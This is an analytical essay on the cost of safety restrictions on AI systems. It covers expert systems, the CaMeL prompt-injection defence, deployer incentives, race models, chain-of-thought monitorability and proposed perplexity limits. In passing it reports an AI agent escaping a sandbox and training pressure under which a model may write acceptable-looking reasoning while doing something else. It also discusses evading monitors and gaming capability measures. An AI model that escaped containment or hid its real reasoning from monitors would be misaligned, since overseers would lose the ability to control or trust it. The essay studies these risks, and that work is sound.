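How long a restriction lasted depended heavily on how great a burden it was, who bore it, and what people could use instead. Description languages and automated driving each have two rows in the table below because restrictions within each field had very different outcomes.

| Case | Restriction | Benefit | Failure | Rival | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
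| MYCIN | Fixed medical vocabulary, short typed replies | Advice as good as specialists' on test cases | Blind to anything outside its terms, slow to use | Phoning a specialist | Retired in 1978 without ward use |
| XCON | If-then rules about Digital's parts | Accurate orders and large savings | Rules went out of date and became hard to change | Human technical editors | In daily use for years, with a permanent team |
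| Cyc | Hand-written logic, split into contexts | Could catch absurd results from other programs | Never complete | Models trained on text | Still unfinished in 2006 |
| NIKL | No "or" and no "not" | Quick classification, without a guarantee | Users moved reasoning into unchecked code | More expressive languages | Some users replaced it |
| CLASSIC | Small language with approved extensions | Early detection of contradictions | Explanations and tools took years of extra work | Specifications prepared by hand | Configured over $4 billion of equipment |
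| Commercial expert systems | Rules for narrow tasks | Cheap, useful programs | Lost their developers, maintainers and users | Ordinary software, rules inside databases | Mostly abandoned, with descendants in banking and tax |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Only actions with a checked guarantee | Proof of safety within a model of the world | No cover for what the model omits | General AI without a gatekeeper | British programme turned to securing software |
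| CaMeL | Plans fixed in advance, policies on each action | Blocks nearly all injection attacks | Blocks many legitimate tasks | Agents with a shell | Too new to judge |
| Written driving planners | Hand-coded driving decisions | Exact obedience to clear laws | Endless exceptions | Learned planners | Largely replaced |
| Written driving checks | Limits such as a minimum following distance | Can overrule a learned planner | Blind to undetected objects | Networks without a separate check | Still in use at several companies |

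A restriction is much easier to keep when the people who bear its burden also benefit from it. Digital and AT&T bore the burden of their own restrictions and kept the savings. With MYCIN, physicians would have done the typing for their patients' benefit. NIKL's designers got a simpler language, while the people who built medical programs with it did the extra work.

### Three parts of the tax

The alignment tax on a restricted system consists of the tasks it can't do, the first cost of writing its rules, and upkeep. For a system that handles n tasks a year, the tax per task is roughly

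tax = Δq·v + (F/T + M)/n

where Δq is the share of tasks that the restriction prevents, v is the value of a completed task, F is the first cost, T is the number of years the system stays in use, and M is the yearly upkeep.

Cyc's restrictions mostly added work up front, while XCON's mostly added maintenance. CaMeL's main drawback seems to be the tasks it prevents a system from completing, although a company with hundreds of tools would also have many policies to maintain.

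A larger volume of work lowers the first cost and upkeep per task, but it doesn't reduce the share of tasks lost. AI models can now draft specifications, proofs and policies cheaply, which lowers F and may lower M. But if CaMeL's policy forbids paying a bill from an untrusted file, that task is still lost, whoever wrote the policy. Lost tasks will therefore probably make up a growing part of the tax, and it matters a great deal which tasks they are.

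### Are the lost tasks the valuable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that they are. Cheng's thesis is that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot fully capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules completely describes what a language model does.
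2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. The rules therefore can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

The problem is in step 3. The expert systems people actually wrote were weaker than today's language models, but that is little evidence about every possible set of rules. A language model is a computer program, so a long enough list of simple arithmetic rules would reproduce it exactly. Cheng could reasonably reply that such a list is not human-readable, since nobody could understand it. But if "readable" means that a person can grasp the whole set, MYCIN's 450 rules were already unreadable, and step 2 no longer describes real expert systems.

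Cheng also uses a story about a cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, to explain why we should expect rules to fall short. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones. That gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut. Every quantity depends on the others, so no list of if-then rules can capture the skill.

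This fits the history of automated driving well, where programmers never finished listing the exceptions to their planning rules. It is less convincing as a claim about the limits of rules in general, because Mobileye's rule for following distance relates six quantities in one line of algebra.

A rule can also restrict an ability without capturing it. A small program can check a proof that it could never have found, and a distance rule can reject a path without representing how the network produced it. Cheng's thesis is therefore a good reason to expect learned models to outperform written rules at open-ended work, but it gives little reason to expect those rules to fail as limits on the models. The word "precisely" in the title is also too strong, because PROSE and tax software do valuable work that people were able to write down.

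### When a deployer would choose the restriction

Even a restriction that benefits society can lose in the market. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how. A deployer, meaning the company that puts a system to work, prefers the restricted version when

s·Δp·L > Δq·v + m

where

- s is the share of any harm that the deployer bears,
- Δp is the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of harm on each task,
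- L is the loss if the harm happens,
- Δq is the completion rate given up,
- v is the value of a completed task, and
- m is the upkeep per task.

The left side is the expected harm that the deployer avoids paying for, and the right side is what the deployer gives up. The model leaves out the first cost on the assumption that somebody has already paid it.

Let Δq be 0.07, the gap between CaMeL's published score and an undefended agent's. The other numbers, v = 1, m = 0.01, Δp = 0.001 and L = 200, are invented. With these numbers, an accident destroys as much value as 200 completed tasks create. The restriction prevents 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 of expected harm per task, at a loss of 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08, so society gains 0.12 per task. But a deployer that bears only a fifth of the harm avoids 0.04 of harm and bears the whole 0.08 loss, so it leaves the restriction off. It will choose the restriction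 only if its share of the harm, s, exceeds 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4.

| Change to the example | Cost per task | Harm prevented per task | Deployer restricts if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Upkeep becomes free | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Better design recovers half the lost tasks | 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Expected penalty of 0.04 for each unrestricted task | 0.04 (net) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
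| Same yearly upkeep spread over a tenth of the tasks | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Restriction costs 30 points of completion | 0.31 | 0.2 | Never |
| Restriction prevents less harm (Δp = 0.0003) | 0.08 | 0.06 | Never |

Liability raises s towards the threshold, which stays at 0.4. Utah took this approach when it barred Nolla, the company in its acne pilot, from disclaiming liability for harm. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If its assets and insurance cover a quarter of the loss, s can't exceed 0.25 however strict the law is, so the company in this example would still leave the restriction off.

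Regulators can lower the threshold instead. An expected penalty of 0.04 for each unrestricted task would halve it, as would a subsidy of 0.04 for each restricted one. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes both penalties and subsidies, including research credits for safety work, credits for consumers who choose safe AI, and penalties for companies that don't comply. It argues that, as in the model, companies take the rewards of AI while society bears the risks.

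Cheaper upkeep makes little difference in the basic example, because lost tasks account for most of the cost. It can still be decisive for a deployer with few tasks, as the fifth row shows.

"Never" means that the restriction would not be worth adopting even for a deployer that bore all the harm. A loss of 30 points is about what Garby and colleagues measured when they switched on CaMeL's policies in 16 banking tasks. The last row could describe a model that has become hard to fool without any restriction. In both cases, refusing the restriction is also the right choice for society.

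Δp is the hardest number to obtain. Measuring a difference of one in a thousand takes many thousands of comparable tasks, and nobody can repeatedly cause catastrophes to test how often a restriction prevents them. A deployer that wants to avoid the burden of a restriction can therefore assume that Δp is small, and it may take a long time for anyone to prove it wrong.

### What competition adds

The deployer in this model has no competitors. Suppose instead that customers annoyed by failed tasks move to a rival that does the work without the restriction, and take other business with them, so that the deployer loses another 0.1 per task. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

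In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied an extreme competition in which only the first team to finish counts. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

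A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams have settled on the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the expected gain is ε·e·safety/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

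safety = μ / (e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

A small μ means that a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. In other words, the alignment tax is high. Lowering the tax therefore reduces the danger even if relations between the teams don't improve. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

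Their most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if all capabilities are public. Weak teams take the risks when capabilities are private, while the leader cuts its precautions when capabilities are public and the runner-up is close behind.

The model leaves out liability, but the same calculation can include it. If the team that causes a disaster also suffers a penalty as large as the prize, five teams choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. This improvement depends on someone still being able to collect the penalty after the disaster.

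Real competition is usually less stark than the model, which has one prize, one level of enmity between all teams and no binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that information about capability could be fuzzier than they assume. Several AI companies can sell similar products at once, and coming second in such a market is still worth a good deal. Digital and AT&T were not racing anyone to configure their own equipment, which may be one reason they could be patient. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a later model in which rivals divide their spending between safety and performance, and examines how the price of computing power changes what they spend on safety.

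These models also treat the tax as fixed. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines it as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, and lets it vary with how capable the technology is. He distinguishes problems with a lasting solution from problems that keep growing. Fire safety is an example of the first kind, because fire-resistant materials also work in larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Computer security is an example of the second, because it has to keep up with every new kind of system. Many problems are a mixture, and need a large effort at first and a small continuing effort afterwards.

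Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then settle. A powerless technology needs almost no safety work, and a mature one has no important safety research left to do, so the tax should be highest in between. He thinks that for AI this peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and where the tax settles. Developers could manage a tax that never exceeds 0.1% fairly easily, but a period in which safety needs a thousand times as much spending as capability would take very serious coordination.

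By this description, a distance rule for cars is close to a lasting solution, while XCON's rules were an ongoing problem. Cotton-Barratt also warns that capability and safety are not really single quantities, and that spending on one kind of AI may be of little use for the next. At many companies, the rule-writing skills of the 1980s were of little use for later kinds of AI.

### Paying the tax only where it matters

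A developer doesn't have to use the safer system for every task. Suppose a much safer system costs 100 times as much to run, because it uses many extra checks or a specially vetted model. If it handles only 0.1% of all actions, it adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total bill. A rival that skips the safer system can charge less, but a 10% difference is far too small to make expensive safety hopeless.

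The deployer's choice changes even more. Suppose that 1% of tasks carry all the risk in the earlier example. The average harm of 0.2 per task becomes 20 on each dangerous task and zero on the rest. If restricting a dangerous task still loses the deployer 0.08, the deployer will restrict it if it bears more than 0.4% of the harm. Even if the restricted system could not do the dangerous tasks at all, the threshold would be only about 5%.

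This is the most promising answer to the competitive problem, but it requires knowing which tasks are dangerous before the system does them. Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. The expensive system then handles about 1,090 actions, which raises the bill by 11%, and the other ten dangerous actions go through the cheap system. If catching nearly all the dangerous actions means flagging 1% of the harmless ones, the bill roughly doubles.

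Real filters miss cases, as Claude Code's classifier did. A filter also needs some way to represent the danger, and MYCIN had no concept that would have marked its cholera advice as needing a second opinion. Harm can also build up over many actions that are each harmless, and an attacker will try to make a dangerous task look ordinary.

Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling access. A company usually gives a few people direct access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them a request, rather than trying to predict which employee will misuse it. Similarly, an AI agent without the password to a payment system can't make a payment, however innocent its plan looks. Deciding which accounts and machines are dangerous is much easier than judging a million tasks. But some dangerous actions don't require a password, and the protection fails if a general tool such as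 a shell offers another way in.

Customers could also choose the expensive system themselves, and probably would for a database they could not risk losing. They would have much less reason to when strangers bear the harm, so the share s matters here too.

### Readable reasoning against internal vectors

Many language models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Having to put the steps into words is a restriction, but it lets people and other programs read them for signs of trouble. Researchers are now actively improving an alternative called latent reasoning, in which the model passes vectors (lists of numbers) from one step to the next and writes only the answer.

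A model that writes out its reasoning must choose each token from a fixed list. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the difference between written and latent reasoning as one of bandwidth. A token from a list of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers could carry 2,048 bits even if only one bit of each number were reliable. These are upper limits, and a model may not use the extra capacity. The token list is also less restrictive than MYCIN's vocabulary, because a model can combine tokens to describe something new.

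So far the extra room has not generally improved accuracy. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared small models of about a billion parameters, the numbers set during training. CODI and SIM-CoT are latent reasoning methods.

| Kind of reasoning | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
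| Vectors (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

Written steps were about six points better than vectors at mathematics. They did worse on the common-sense questions, but answering without any reasoning did best there, so that test is weak evidence for reasoning in vectors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly reports that written steps were better at exact arithmetic and vectors were better at tasks that involve exploring many possibilities. Its vector models also depended on a gradual training schedule. Without it, accuracy on one logic test fell from 99.8% to 52.4%.

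Vector reasoning may be catching up with written reasoning in mathematics. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier vector methods fell behind written reasoning in models above a billion parameters, and that the gap widened with size. The paper's new method came within one point of written reasoning on school mathematics in a model with three billion parameters. It also made the thinking phase 2.5 times faster when the written steps were compact formulas and 6.9 times faster when they were ordinary sentences. Frontier models are vastly larger, so this doesn't show that vectors would match written reasoning there. But if the result holds at scale, readable reasoning will be substantially slower than vector reasoning, a difference that customers notice.

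It is less clear how much the readable steps improve safety. Ferreira and colleagues added to some questions a remark from the user favouring a particular answer, and trained monitors to detect when this hint had changed the model's answer. The monitors' performance depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. A probe that read the model's internal activity as it produced the answer performed well most consistently. In mathematics, monitors that read the written steps could match the probe, because a model that followed the hint often gave an answer that didn't fit its working.

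Fan and colleagues could also translate their model's vectors back into most of the intended steps, so vectors are less opaque than they sound. But the researchers had trained the model to match written steps, and the probes likewise learned from labelled examples of one known behaviour. A person who reads a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to label, which is a strong reason to keep the text even where a probe does better on a test.

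Developers have so far offered more tools for checking whether reasoning is readable than promises to keep it readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that reasoning in vectors limits what people can see, and recommends studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning visible. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring whether a person can follow the steps and whether the steps contain everything needed to reach the answer. They found that several frontier models scored highly. Developers can use the measure to see whether a design change makes reasoning less readable, but using it doesn't commit them to reject the change.

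Readability can also deteriorate without any switch to vectors. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally put this kind of pressure on Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second such incident at the company. A company that wants to keep the restriction therefore has to keep working on it, as Digital did with its rules.

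### Agreeing on a limit

If every developer accepted the same restriction, none would lose customers to a less restricted rival. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an agreement of this kind. It would limit how capable AI systems may become but let developers choose how to build them.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. In the race model, public information of this kind makes things worse. But that result assumes the teams can't make agreements, and an agreement is hard to check without such information.

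Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They said that in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

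Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to using this measure as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes them.

The measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on the general capability scale that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

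Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily make its measured perplexity look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, yet could be extremely capable. In a milder version, 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a billionth of the probability it should. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.21, which raises perplexity by 23% but leaves the model just as good at almost everything else.

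Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour people don't intend. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan recommends also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

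A rule about perplexity has familiar weaknesses of a small vocabulary. It doesn't prevent a company from gaining capability in ways that perplexity misses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. It adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently.

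Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test data, but they worry more about gaming. They would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Even then, an auditor might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick or a sincere attempt to build a better model.

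Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit is in place, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were later relaxed, or somebody stole the methods, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods as well, though they note that almost every plan for slowing AI builds up some unused progress.

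They still support the limit, because it would gain time and set a standard that people could improve. That seems right for a first agreement, since people would probably notice the most obvious tricks and could change the rules in response. But their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance, and OpenAI has not proposed one.
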